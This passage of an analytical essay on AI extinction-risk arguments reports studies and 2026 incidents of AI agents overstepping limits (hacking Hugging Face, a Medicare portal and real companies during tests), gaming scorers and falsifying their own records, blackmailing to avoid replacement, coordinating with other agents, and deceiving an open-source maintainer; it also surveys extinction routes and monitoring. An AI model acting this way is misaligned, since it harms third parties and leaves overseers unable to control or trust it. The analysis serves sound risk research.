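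Failing a test can change the estimated chance of misalignment much more than passing it does. If only 2% of misaligned systems and 0.1% of aligned ones would fail, a failure raises the chance of misalignment from 50% to about 95%, while a pass barely changes it. This could happen if misaligned systems were very good at hiding their goals. But advocates who believe this should expect very few failures, and frequent failures would be evidence against that part of their view.

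The objection is a good reason to distrust anyone who is nearly certain of extinction. But it does not show that the risk is small, since someone who puts the risk at zero also needs evidence.

### The philosophical steps do not follow

Müller and Cannon object that the standard argument uses "intelligence" in two senses. The first is instrumental intelligence, the ability to find effective means to a given goal. The second is general intelligence, which also includes the ability to ask whether the goal is worth pursuing.

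The extinction argument depends on two claims. The first, that AI will become more intelligent than people, is meant to show that people would lose control. The second, the orthogonality thesis, separates intelligence from goals and is meant to show that losing control would be dangerous. Müller and Cannon think the first claim requires "intelligence" to mean general intelligence, while the second is plausible only for instrumental intelligence. If so, the two claims can't be combined, just as we can't conclude that the Thames holds money because a bank holds money and the Thames has a bank. They think that if "intelligence" has the same meaning in both claims, at least one is false.

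Häggström replied that a system able to reconsider its goals might still keep them, because it would judge them by those same goals. Some people are also counterexamples, since they have general intelligence in this sense but have thought carefully about cruel aims and kept them.

An advocate can also use the instrumental sense of intelligence throughout. Müller and Cannon might refuse to call a system superintelligent if it were better than any person at biology, strategy and deception but never asked whether its goal was worthwhile. Such a system could still do most of what Carlsmith's argument requires, because an agent does not have to think about ethics to outmanoeuvre people. Müller and Cannon accept that AI with only instrumental intelligence could do very serious damage if people designed or used it badly.

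Thorstad argues that even the mathematical defences of instrumental convergence are too weak to support the argument, and this criticism is harder to answer. Those defences are theorems that build on a simple idea. Suppose a robot comes to a fork where the left path leads to one room and the right path leads to a hall with three more. The robot can settle in only one of the four rooms, and each is equally likely to be its favourite. It therefore has a 75% chance of turning right. With 99 rooms off the hall, the chance would be 99%. For most possible goals, the better path is the one that leaves more options open, and having more options is a kind of power.

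This result is much weaker than the claim that AI systems will take control from people, for three reasons:

- Training does not choose goals at random. If it made 90% of robots prefer the room on the left, only 10% would turn right.
- Having many options does not require taking them from others. The robot can enter the hall without locking anybody out.
- The robot stops once it reaches the room it wants, whereas the argument needs agents that keep gaining power.

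Advocates can reply that their argument is about the goals developers are likely to produce, not all possible goals. It requires only that those goals make resistance worthwhile often enough for agents that can plan. A system whose goal is to grow as many roses as possible would have a reason to resist shutdown even if most other goals gave no such reason.

Losing the theorems weakens confident predictions the most. MIRI's estimate of a more than 90% chance of extinction requires power-seeking to be very likely across a wide range of goals. Carlsmith's estimate of a more than 10% chance of permanent disempowerment is compatible with a much higher chance that systems never seek power. Ruling out any risk from misalignment would require showing that highly intelligent systems must have good goals or cannot seek power in harmful ways. Thorstad does not claim this, and Müller and Cannon do not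 show it.

### AI is a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor accept that AI will have very large effects but expect them to arrive slowly. *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025) uses "normal" to mean that AI resembles earlier technologies that changed the world, such as electricity and the internet, rather than something like a separate species. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) adds that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable.

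In the Persuasion interview *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan calls existential threats "valid things to worry about" and welcomes research on them. But he thinks many bottlenecks delay a more capable model's effects on the world. Companies have to turn the model into products, reorganise how their staff work, and satisfy regulators. He expects this to take decades.

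Business surveys support him so far. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives, in which nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by only 1.4% over the next three years. If AI gains influence this slowly, people should have time to notice dangerous systems and restrict them.

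But slow adoption does not slow attackers. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledged this in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026. A hospital might need years to introduce an AI system safely, while a criminal could use the same system against the hospital on the day of its release. For misuse, they therefore argue instead that society can become more resilient.

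Narayanan and Kapoor take their main example from computer security. For years, anyone has been able to download automated tools that find weaknesses in software at a scale no person could match. Attackers could use these tools, but so could defenders, who had the advantage of full access to their own systems, and the tools became an important part of defence. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI could follow the same path if governments help schools, hospitals and power companies test their systems.

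There are several ways to prevent a biological attack, because an attacker needs materials, equipment and practical skill as well as information. Governments could require companies to screen orders for synthetic DNA and could track access to dangerous materials. These measures would help whether or not the attacker used AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor are much less hopeful about restricting AI itself. Controls on nuclear weapons work partly because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain. They argue that AI has no similar physical bottleneck and that rivals can match the best systems within months. Keeping dangerous abilities from spreading would therefore require increasingly severe controls on what companies may release and what researchers may share. They also point out that the American government once restricted encryption software because it might help criminals, before encryption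 became the basis of online banking.

The journalist Derek Thompson agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about jobs but not about danger. He thinks AI is abnormal because it gains abilities that even its developers did not expect, and that this can justify governments stopping companies from selling dangerous products. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that the transition will not be smooth by default, and that many hospitals and power grids are at real risk. Their plan depends on governments investing in resilience, and they admit that the United States has a poor record of doing so.

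It is also a plan for dealing with misuse, whereas the extinction argument is mainly about misalignment. A misaligned agent, like a criminal, does not need to wait for AI to be widely adopted. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did so during a test at OpenAI, before thousands of businesses had come to depend on them.

In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, published on 14 September, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) present their position as a middle ground between the cybersecurity and AI safety communities. They say the AI safety community sees these incidents largely as a crisis of alignment, which will become harder to solve as agents learn to reason covertly. Kapoor and Narayanan had already argued in 2024 that safety is not a property of a model. On that view, safety also depends on what surrounds the system, so developers should not rely on training it to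 behave perfectly.

The two sides disagree most about whether ordinary controls, such as restricted permissions, isolated computers and monitoring, can contain agents far more capable than today's. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a forum post, calls it "deeply wrong" to see AI as just a new tool that people can control without technical breakthroughs, though it accepts that Narayanan and Kapoor's policies may still be correct. The break-in shows that OpenAI's controls failed, but it doesn't show whether stricter use of familiar methods would have prevented it. Newport thinks common-sense precautions would prevent such incidents.

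Rivals' ability to catch up within months matters less if ordinary controls are enough, because rivals can use the same controls. But if control requires a breakthrough, the leading company might delay a dangerous system until it could control it, only for a less careful competitor to release an equally dangerous one a few months later.

Narayanan and Kapoor offer good reasons to expect most of AI's effects on the economy to take decades. If a takeover would require AI to run much of the economy first, Hubinger's estimate for the next ten years looks too high. Their argument applies less to a sudden attack, and a risk that takes 50 years to arrive could still be worth preventing.

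### The danger is people, not machines

Many critics think that the main danger comes from people who build AI carelessly, use it maliciously or believe too much of what companies say about it. The roboticist Noel Sharkey has blamed many of its risks on "the natural stupidity of believing the hype". Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct this line of thought as the Argument from Human Frailty. In outline:

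1. AI can pose an existential risk only if people fail in some way.
2. People can therefore reduce the risk by reducing those failings.
3. There are already good reasons to do this, whether or not AI could cause extinction.
4. There is therefore little need to spend much on scenarios in which AI takes over.

Human frailty, in this sense, includes ignorance, forgetfulness, selfishness and recklessness, as well as the failings of organisations. A developer might train a system on bad data, a user might trust it too much, and a regulator might protect an industry instead of the public. Newport's account of the Hugging Face break-in fits the argument because he blames OpenAI's recklessness rather than any new kind of machine.

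Breakthrough Journal similarly finds little evidence that the agents acted of their own volition, and points out that software can do terrible damage without being autonomous. But the extinction argument requires only that a system persistently works towards a harmful result, whether or not it has volition in any deep sense.

The first step of the argument is open to doubt. Swoboda and colleagues describe researchers who work separately and each make a reasonable advance, but whose advances together create a serious danger. A defender could reply that someone must have combined the advances carelessly, and that carelessness is a human failing. But by that standard, almost any harm from technology would count as due to human frailty. The first step would then be true but of little use, because it would not identify which failings to correct.

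To identify them, researchers would have to study how a takeover might happen. For example, they would need to know whether a developer should worry most about bad training data, weak barriers between computers, or staff who approve an agent's requests without reading them. The argument was supposed to show that little of this work was needed.

An accident can also have two necessary causes. The operators at Chernobyl broke safety rules in 1986, and their reactor's design made it unstable at low power. Either better conduct or a better reactor could have prevented the disaster. Similarly, a takeover would need human mistakes, but that does not make alignment research unnecessary, because an aligned system might do no harm even when its operators made mistakes.

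Swoboda and colleagues raise two further difficulties. People can learn from their mistakes with most technologies, but if superintelligence is dangerous, humanity might have only one chance to respond correctly. People may also be unable to overcome their failings well enough. The computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun disagree so widely about the danger that at least one of them must be badly wrong, which suggests that humanity may not be able to judge the risk well.

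The argument supports spending more on inspections, security and better management at AI companies. These measures would reduce several kinds of harm, and might well prevent more deaths per dollar than another study of superintelligence. But the argument has no bearing on whether a superintelligence would be dangerous. If it would be, human failings increase the danger, because the people responsible for controlling it would have them too.

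## Whether AI systems act against their developers' intentions

The second premise of the risk argument is that training can give agents goals their developers did not intend, and the third is that such agents will usually try to avoid shutdown and gain power. Researchers can partly test both premises on existing systems. For a long time they relied mostly on invented scenarios, but in 2026 agents also broke into the computers of real organisations. Human mistakes played a part in these break-ins, which AI companies disclosed the same year.

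### A conflict built by the experimenters

In *Agentic Misalignment*, published in June 2025, Anthropic's researchers gave 16 models from several companies the job of handling email at a fictional firm. In the best-known scenario, the model read that an executive was having an affair and planned to replace the model that afternoon. Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 in 80%. In a more extreme version, the executive was trapped in a server room with lethally low oxygen, and most of the models were willing to cancel the automatic call for help.

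The experiment supports the third premise because the models acted to prevent their own replacement. But the researchers designed the scenario so that harming the executive was almost the only way to do that. The 96% figure therefore doesn't estimate how often a model would blackmail someone in a real office, and Anthropic said at the time that it had seen no such behaviour in real use.

The models might also have been playing along with an obvious fiction. Claude Opus 4's reasoning gives some evidence against this. It attempted blackmail in 55% of the runs where it wrote that the situation was real, and in 7% of the runs where it wrote that it was in a test. If it had only been acting out a story, one would expect more blackmail in the runs it described as tests. The result also supports the worry that models may behave better when they recognise a test.

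### Cheating on impossible tasks

The break-in at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, began with a test of hacking ability called ExploitGym. In each task, an agent must exploit a specified weakness in software and retrieve a secret string of text, the "flag". In July 2026 OpenAI gave these tasks to tens of thousands of agents. It intended to isolate the agents from one another, and it had switched off many of the safeguards that protect its public products.

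METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and that around 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of an internal research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI has released to the public. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the agents ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data.

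Most of the trouble came from tasks that the agents could not solve. Before the incident, 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model. These tasks were 22% of the total but 93% of those the agents discussed with each other, so each was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a task outside the group.

Early accounts assumed that the agents attacked Hugging Face to look for answers. Fortune (2026) reported this on 29 July and quoted Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". A month later, METR reported that the agents had already worked out how to produce the flags, but expected an automatic scorer to check whether they had obtained them in the permitted way. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check this, so the agents could have cheated successfully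 days earlier, and the attack did not improve their scores.

Some agents also falsified records of their own actions. METR found clear evidence of this in about 7% of the transcripts, all from small trials, and agents showed an interest in tampering in at least 20%. In every case the investigators saw, the agent's written reasoning was about fooling the scorer, not people. That makes a plot against OpenAI's staff less likely, but the false records would also have misled anyone who relied on them.

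The agents often recognised that they were doing something wrong. One wrote that it should not cause unauthorised harm to real infrastructure, and paused. Another agent then set a six-minute deadline and told it to go ahead, and it did. Of the 533 agents that had been using the message board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% took part. A few refused, including one that called the activity "clearly unethical" and added, "We won't." The agents that recognised the wrong and took part anyway illustrate Carlsmith's worry that a system can understand what people want without pursuing it.

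OpenAI has also published evidence about where the behaviour came from. During a training run that contributed to the research model, agents increasingly searched for hidden files and probed the limits of their tools, and the training then reinforced these habits. In one case, OpenAI asked an agent to recreate a software package. The agent briefly considered in its reasoning whether exploiting a flaw to reach the original was allowed, and concluded, "Fine." It copied the original and received a high reward. OpenAI says only that such rewards "may have contributed" to the attack. Still, this is close to a direct observation of the second premise, since the training rewarded the agent for copying software that the developers had asked it to recreate.

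The independent evidence has important gaps. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and did not examine how the behaviour arose in training. They had far too much material to read, so they used copies of GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it, even though other copies of that model had taken part in the attack. METR noticed no lies in the analysis but says it cannot rule them out. The investigators could not question the research model because OpenAI had blocked access to it.

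### Whether the agents knew that their targets were real

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. Starting on 23 July, the company reviewed 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude had broken into the systems of three real organisations. The incidents involved six runs, or about one in 23,500.

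Claude's task in each run was to find a flag by breaking into the computers of a fictional company. The instructions told it that everything was a simulation without internet access. In fact, a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, had left the internet open. The three models involved reacted differently when they met signs that their targets were real:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company that shared a name with the fictional target, and reached several hundred rows of its live database. In all four runs it eventually recognised that the company was real, and it never stopped for that reason.
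- Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems. Its reasoning had noted that this would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, but then concluded that it was in a simulation.
- A newer research model broke into one company's application, worked out that the company had nothing to do with the exercise, and stopped.

Anthropic says it saw no evidence of a model pursuing "a goal of its own", and considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. This is convincing for the research model but less convincing for Opus 4.7. Anthropic says Opus 4.7 continued because it assumed the real company was part of the challenge, but also reports that the model reasoned this way in only two of the four runs. Anthropic also has an obvious interest in blaming the test instead of Claude.

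When the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Mythos 5, it deliberately allowed access to the open internet to measure what the models could really do. It also switched off the filters that block dangerous hacking. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs in which agents had to solve a security challenge on a simulated network. Between 25 and 28 July, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations.

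| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a publicly used open-source project. It invented several people to pressure the maintainer to accept the code. When someone publicly challenged it, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

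Mythos 5 took such actions in 21% of its runs, but a smaller share of agents came up with the idea independently. One agent took most of the actions in a sustained effort. It also left public messages and reusable accounts, which later agents found and used.

AISI identifies several causes that people could have removed, including a mistake in some prompts that made the challenge look impossible by legitimate means and the lack of any instruction not to deceive people. The apparent impossibility can't be the whole explanation, because in some runs an agent behaved this way even though it had the instructions it needed to solve the challenge properly. AISI also doesn't know when the agents understood that they were dealing with real people, and its evidence is mixed.

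Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, calls this sort of conduct "genie behavior". A genie in a story grants a wish in a way the wisher would never have accepted, and it can do a lot of harm without wanting anything for itself.

### An ordinary research task

All of these agents had been told to break into something, so it's perhaps unsurprising that some broke into the wrong target. The agent in the Medicare case had been given no such instruction. On 18 June 2026, this OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicine through a statistics portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. Academics use the portal for the same purpose.

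When the Medicare portal refused some of the agent's requests, the agent got round the restrictions and opened files that were not public. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes the Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, as saying that the agent "didn't accept 'no' for an answer". The files included aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records. According to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026), the agent also wrote files to an internal server, though nobody has published what those files contained.

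Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) describes the break-in as possibly the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website. Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor". The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* quotes OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, calling the break-in "not super sophisticated". The incident matters because the agent's task did not call for hacking, and a clear refusal did not stop the agent.

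It also took a long time to come to light:

| Incident | When it happened | When those running the agents discovered it | How they discovered it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's three break-ins | From April 2026 | 24 July | A review of old transcripts |
| Medicare portal | 18 June | 11 August | A review of earlier misconduct by agents |
| Hugging Face | 10–13 July | 19–20 July | A security alert about OpenAI's own systems |
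| AISI's runs | 25–28 July | 28 July | An alert about data leaving a test system |

OpenAI took 54 days to discover the Medicare breach and another 30 to tell the Australian government, which it did by writing to a public mailbox. It had an early warning of the Hugging Face intrusion in late May, when one of its teams saw agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet. But the people who responded to an outage in early July did not understand what that behavior meant. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI connected it to its own agents four days later.

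The victims often did not notice the intrusions. The first two organisations that Anthropic managed to contact had not detected them. At a parliamentary hearing on 6 October, Kwon agreed that the Medicare breach might never have come to light if OpenAI had not reported it. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI has informed more than 100 organisations worldwide of security incidents involving misaligned agents. The number of known cases therefore depends heavily on how hard AI companies look for them, and the true number is probably higher.

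### What the sceptics' claim covers

Breakthrough Journal says there is "no clear evidence of dangerous misalignment" in "commercially released models, subject to reasonable safeguards". It compares the incidents to test flights, in which engineers push a prototype to extremes to learn how it will fail. On this view, it would be a mistake to judge released models by these incidents.

The Medicare case does not refute this claim, because the agent ran on an unreleased model that OpenAI was evaluating at the time. AISI sees no clear indication of similar activity outside testing.

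But Breakthrough Journal goes too far when it says that every high-profile incident involved training models in settings explicitly designed to test their limits and controls. GPT-5.6 Sol is a released model, and copies of it took part in both the Hugging Face attack and AISI's incident, although with some of its safeguards switched off. The Medicare agent was being tested, but on a question that an ordinary customer might ask, and nothing in the task called for testing the portal's security. A failure on an ordinary task like this is more worrying than one in an extreme test, which is weak evidence of how a model will behave in normal use.

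The claim also depends on what "reasonable safeguards" means. If it means the instructions, filters and monitors that companies add to their products, the claim is mostly about those safeguards. It doesn't address what the model would do if they failed, or if a company used the model internally without them. The claim is also about a lack of evidence, and the reviews that uncovered these incidents examined tests and training, not the work that agents do for customers.

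### Rewarded cheating or goals of their own

People have interpreted the incidents in two main ways. One investigator of the Hugging Face attack, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called it a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". People who take this view see the incidents as early signs of AI systems adopting aims nobody gave them and working together to achieve those aims.

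An essay in Breakthrough Journal attributes the agents' behaviour to training that had rewarded cheating. It says OpenAI made the cheating worse by giving the agents impossible tasks, enormous computing budgets and a poorly secured environment, and adds that people also learn to behave badly when they are rewarded for it.

These readings conflict less than they seem to, because an agent that has learned to get a high score by any available route already has a goal its developers did not intend. Evidence that training rewarded cheating therefore supports the second premise. How far the habit extends is still disputed. Agents might cheat only on scored tests, or they might be generally willing to ignore limits that stand between them and their task. The Medicare case is some evidence for the wider habit, because that agent had no hacking challenge to beat. But OpenAI was evaluating the agent,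 so it may still have been trying to get a good score.

The strongest evidence for new aims is that some agents stopped working on their own tasks. According to OpenAI, they began to collect access, credentials and other things useful to the group. Some took part in experiments that could ruin their own chances of passing. An agent pursuing only its own score would have no obvious reason to do this.

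However, there is a less dramatic explanation, which is that the group's aims may have come from two things OpenAI had rewarded, high scores and teamwork, in a combination it had not foreseen. The agents that organised these experiments looked for volunteers whose scores had little left to lose. One recruiter argued that an agent whose cheating already showed in its records would suffer "NO scoring value loss" by helping. OpenAI had also trained its models to cooperate on shared tasks, and it thinks the agents carried this habit over to tasks they were supposed to do alone.

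The evidence for the third premise is weaker. The agents gained power in a modest sense by taking over accounts and servers as a means to an end, as instrumental convergence predicts. But the risk argument requires that they would have kept that power after their tasks ended, and their behavior does not show this. Anthropic found no attempt by Claude to copy itself elsewhere or deliberately escape its test environment, and AISI found no attempt to break out of its closed environment.

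The Hugging Face case is harder to judge. After 13 July the agents turned back to OpenAI's own network, and by 19 July they had full administrator access to a research cluster. This episode matters most for the third premise because the agents were taking control of their developer's systems. METR did not investigate it, since the period it agreed with OpenAI ended on 13 July, so the public has only OpenAI's account.

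### Evidence that alignment can improve

Some of the same evidence suggests that developers can reduce this behaviour. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model compromises the systems around it during ExploitGym. When OpenAI added the instructions and surrounding software that ChatGPT uses, the tendency fell by a factor of more than 100 in some cases. OpenAI made this measurement itself, and the result shows that instructions and software can change a model's behaviour without showing that its goals have improved.

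A hundredfold reduction in the number of agents that try to compromise their surroundings would help a great deal, but perhaps not enough when agents can recruit each other. If 10% of 10,000 agents would otherwise try, the reduction would cut the number from 1,000 to 10. A single agent created the message board behind the Hugging Face attack, and more than 50 others joined the board within a few hours. Ten agents could therefore still start something similar, although the others would presumably be less willing to join.

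Anthropic expresses "cautious optimism", partly because only the newest of its three models stopped when it realised its target was real. The company admits that this was not a controlled comparison. If one of the three had been picked at random to stop, it would have been the newest a third of the time. Mythos 5, the second newest, also accounted for most of what went wrong at AISI, so newer models have not been reliably better.

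The agents that refused to join the attack had the same training as those that took part. This is also encouraging, because it means the training had not removed every limit on what the agents would do. When one agent proposed emailing a dataset's owner to ask for access and invited ethical objections, another agent objected. OpenAI now hopes to strengthen such tendencies by rewarding models that report a broken task or stop safely, and by teaching them to distrust instructions from agents with no authority over them. Kwon told the Australian inquiry that alignment now uses a "low double-digit percentage" of the company's computing power. OpenAI has yet to show that these efforts work on tasks unlike the ones it trains on.

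Monitoring could catch misconduct that training fails to prevent. OpenAI calculates that its current system for reading models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. But OpenAI improved its monitors with hindsight about this incident. They may do worse against new kinds of behaviour, or against agents that don't write down their intentions.

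### Results that would favour one reading

METR has proposed investigations that could do much to settle the dispute. According to The Decoder, METR wants independent researchers to be able to run the models involved in an incident and try to reproduce the behaviour in similar situations. They would also search the training data to see how often similar behaviour occurred. The most thorough method is an ablation, in which researchers train a model without part of the data and see how it differs.

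An ablation would test Breakthrough Journal's explanation. Researchers would train two copies of a model, removing every rewarded case of cheating from the training of one. If that copy respected limits even on unfamiliar tasks, rewarded cheating would be the likely cause, and developers would know what to fix. If both copies broke into other people's systems equally often, something else would be the cause. Finding every rewarded case would be difficult because the most important ones are those that nobody noticed.

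Researchers could also repeat the tests with solvable tasks, clear limits and an easy way to give up. If the sceptical reading is right, most of the misconduct should then disappear. AISI's runs are already slight evidence against that reading, because one agent misbehaved even though a legitimate solution was available, but the agent's instructions had not ruled out deception.

A test of the third premise would need to distinguish an agent's pursuit of its task from power-seeking. Researchers could let an agent gain extra access during a task, tell it that the task is over and the score is final, and ask it to give up the access. An agent that was only pursuing a high score would have no reason to refuse. If agents with very different tasks kept their access anyway, or hid it, this would be much better evidence of power-seeking than anything that happened in the summer of 2026.

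The claim about released products is the easiest to refute, because one serious case with the normal safeguards in place would be enough. Confirming it would take far more work. A company that checks n independent runs and finds no incidents can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/n. To show that a product's rate is at least a hundred times lower than the one in 23,500 that Anthropic found in its tests, the company would have to check about seven million runs and find no incidents.

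## Whether an AI system could kill at scale before people stopped it

The agents that broke into other organisations' computers in 2026 did not kill anybody. To kill people on a large scale, an AI system would need a physical means and enough time to use it before people noticed and stopped the system. Analysts have studied the means in some detail. Nobody can safely test whether people would react in time, but AI companies' responses to the break-ins provide some evidence.

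### Three routes to extinction

In May 2025 the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, published the report *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. In *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Vermeer (2025) explains that he and two colleagues on the report, an engineer and a mathematician, started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, and then tried to disprove it. They asked only whether an AI could succeed in killing everyone, not whether it would try. They did not count a collapse of civilisation that left survivors as extinction.

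They examined nuclear war, engineered disease and deliberate changes to the climate.

Vermeer writes that even if an AI somehow launched all of the world's 12,000 or so nuclear warheads, some people would probably survive. People live in too many places for the explosions to reach them all, the fires would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to contaminate all the farmland. RAND's finding contradicts the CNN article republished by Scripps News, which describes nuclear weapons as "generally understood to be capable of killing off all human life".

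Even if a nuclear war could not cause extinction, it would still be a mass-casualty disaster or a collapse of civilisation. Lili Xia, Alan Robock and colleagues estimated in 2022 that a nuclear war between the United States and Russia could kill more than 5 billion people in their worst case, mostly through hunger. RAND did not rule out AI starting such a war. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*, RAND considered three ways this might happen: a government could give AI a role in launch decisions, an AI could deceive the people who make them, or an AI could take control of the weapons without permission.

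Disease was harder to rule out. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave about 830,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. To leave only 4,000 alive, a disease would have to kill all but one person in every two million. RAND's team thought engineered diseases could probably kill nearly everyone they reached. The main obstacle would be communities that isolated themselves, which the AI would have to find and attack separately. Vermeer calls this a plausible extinction threat. The RAND report, as The Sociable quotes it, is more cautious. The team could not determine whether extinction by this route was likely, but wrote that "we cannot rule out the possibility".

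The climate route was the clearest threat. Ordinary global warming would leave some places habitable, perhaps near the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide, and a few hundred million tonnes of them could make the whole Earth uninhabitable. The report calls this "a true extinction threat", but adds that "it is unclear how AI might be instrumental in causing this effect".

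Breakthrough Journal summarises the nuclear finding correctly and points out that the exchange could still kill hundreds of millions or even billions of people. It overstates the climate finding by saying RAND found AI-driven extinction by this route plausible, when RAND was far more confident about what the gases could do than about AI's part in producing them. Breakthrough Journal also asks why an AI able to secretly take over factories to heat the planet could not use them to make more warheads. Part of the answer is that warheads need nuclear material that governments guard and track, whereas the gases are ordinary industrial products.

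The main weakness of the climate route is, in any case, that it would be hard to keep secret. In 2018 atmospheric scientists reported an unexplained rise of about 13,000 tonnes a year in emissions of a banned industrial gas, and other researchers later traced much of it to eastern China. An AI that released 300 million tonnes over 30 years would emit 10 million tonnes a year, more than 700 times as much. However, the scientists took about five years to notice and report the rise.

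How quickly each route works affects the chance of stopping it. The times below are rough and do not come from RAND.

| Route | RAND's conclusion about extinction | Time in which people could respond |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | No plausible way for AI to cause it | About half an hour after a long-range missile launch |
| Engineered disease | Not ruled out | Weeks to months |
| Potent greenhouse gases | A true threat, but AI's role is unclear | Years |

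Nuclear war is the fastest route, and people would have almost no time to stop it once it began, but it would leave survivors. The route with the strongest physical case for killing everyone is the slowest, so people would have the most time to prevent it. This could change if someone combined several methods, which the RAND report describes as realistic. For example, a disease would not have to kill nearly everyone if a nuclear attack on the surviving towns followed. A small population of survivors might also die out in a later natural disaster.

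### The abilities an AI would need

RAND's team concluded that an AI would need four things to cause extinction by any of these routes, and would fail without any one of them:

- the objective of causing human extinction
- control of the physical systems that create the threat, such as weapons or chemical plants
- the ability to persuade or deceive people into helping, and to avoid detection for long enough
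- the ability to keep running after the people who maintain it have gone.

Vermeer thinks people could plausibly build a system with all four, perhaps without intending to. But he writes that none of the extinction scenarios could happen by accident, because each would take a long, deliberate effort.

RAND's finding about intent applies to the three ways of killing people it studied, none of which involved machines building an industry of their own. It therefore conflicts less than it appears to with MIRI's argument that people could die as a side effect, like the crabgrass on a building site. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) also argues that catastrophe does not require hostility or an intention to harm, and that it could come about through misaligned systems, harmful human use, failures within organisations or competition to deploy AI.

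*Why They Disagree* (2025) maps the reasoning of optimists and pessimists about AI. A speaker on the optimistic side argues against the industrial scenario, claiming that the Earth doesn't have the energy and materials for runaway growth by machines, and that a system which destroys its environment destroys itself. The claim about energy is doubtful, because the Earth receives several thousand times as much energy from the sun as people now use. Machines also don't need crops or breathable air, so they might keep working in conditions that would kill people. Shortages of particular materials and the time needed to build factories are more serious obstacles.

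The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch organisation that campaigns on such risks, objected to RAND's whole approach in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*. It saw no reason for an advanced AI to limit itself to three methods that people had already thought of. It also argued that conquerors seldom kill everyone. The Netherlands, a country of 9 million people, surrendered in 1940 after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam. The organisation argued that once an AI was in control, it could take as long as it liked to cause extinction, by any means it chose.

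The point about control is good, because RAND calculated how hard it would be to kill everyone directly, not how hard it would be to make them submit. But the Dutch example shows less than the Observatory suggests. It leaves out the soldiers who had already died, and the bombing worked as a threat because a large German army was already in the country. An AI would need a substitute for that army. The occupation also ended after five years because people elsewhere had kept fighting, and if an AI controlled the whole world, nobody would be left outside to do that.

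The Observatory's first objection is harder to assess. One reader of its reply wrote that a concrete example would have helped, and another asked for a strategy that RAND had missed. The Observatory admits that much of its scenario is speculative and that calculations could do little to prove or disprove it.

### Acting in the physical world

Toby Walsh argues that intelligence is not power. He has discussed how AI might kill people through a bioweapon, a nuclear war or a machine that turns everything into paperclips. All three scenarios require physical materials and machinery as well as a clever plan. Similarly, even the cleverest prisoner can't get out without getting a key or talking a guard into opening the door. Two of the four things on RAND's list, control of physical systems and survival without human help, also depend partly on what an AI has access to.

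An AI system can use its intelligence to get access, though. In July, OpenAI's agents gained full control of one of the company's research clusters because they were good at hacking. A laboratory or a missile base is much harder to reach through a computer. In the article republished by Scripps News, Heidy Khlaaf mentioned Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear facilities. The facilities were not connected to the internet, which made the attack harder, but the attackers found a way to get the worm inside on a USB drive.

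Eric Xing, who has doctorates in both microbiology and computer science, told CNN that a design for a virus is only a small part of the work. He compared the rest to building with Lego without instructions. The temperature, the surroundings and the order of the steps all have to be right, and if one piece is out of place "the whole thing collapses". He also said that designs for chemical weapons are already on the internet, but attacks are rare because governments control the materials and enforce the law.

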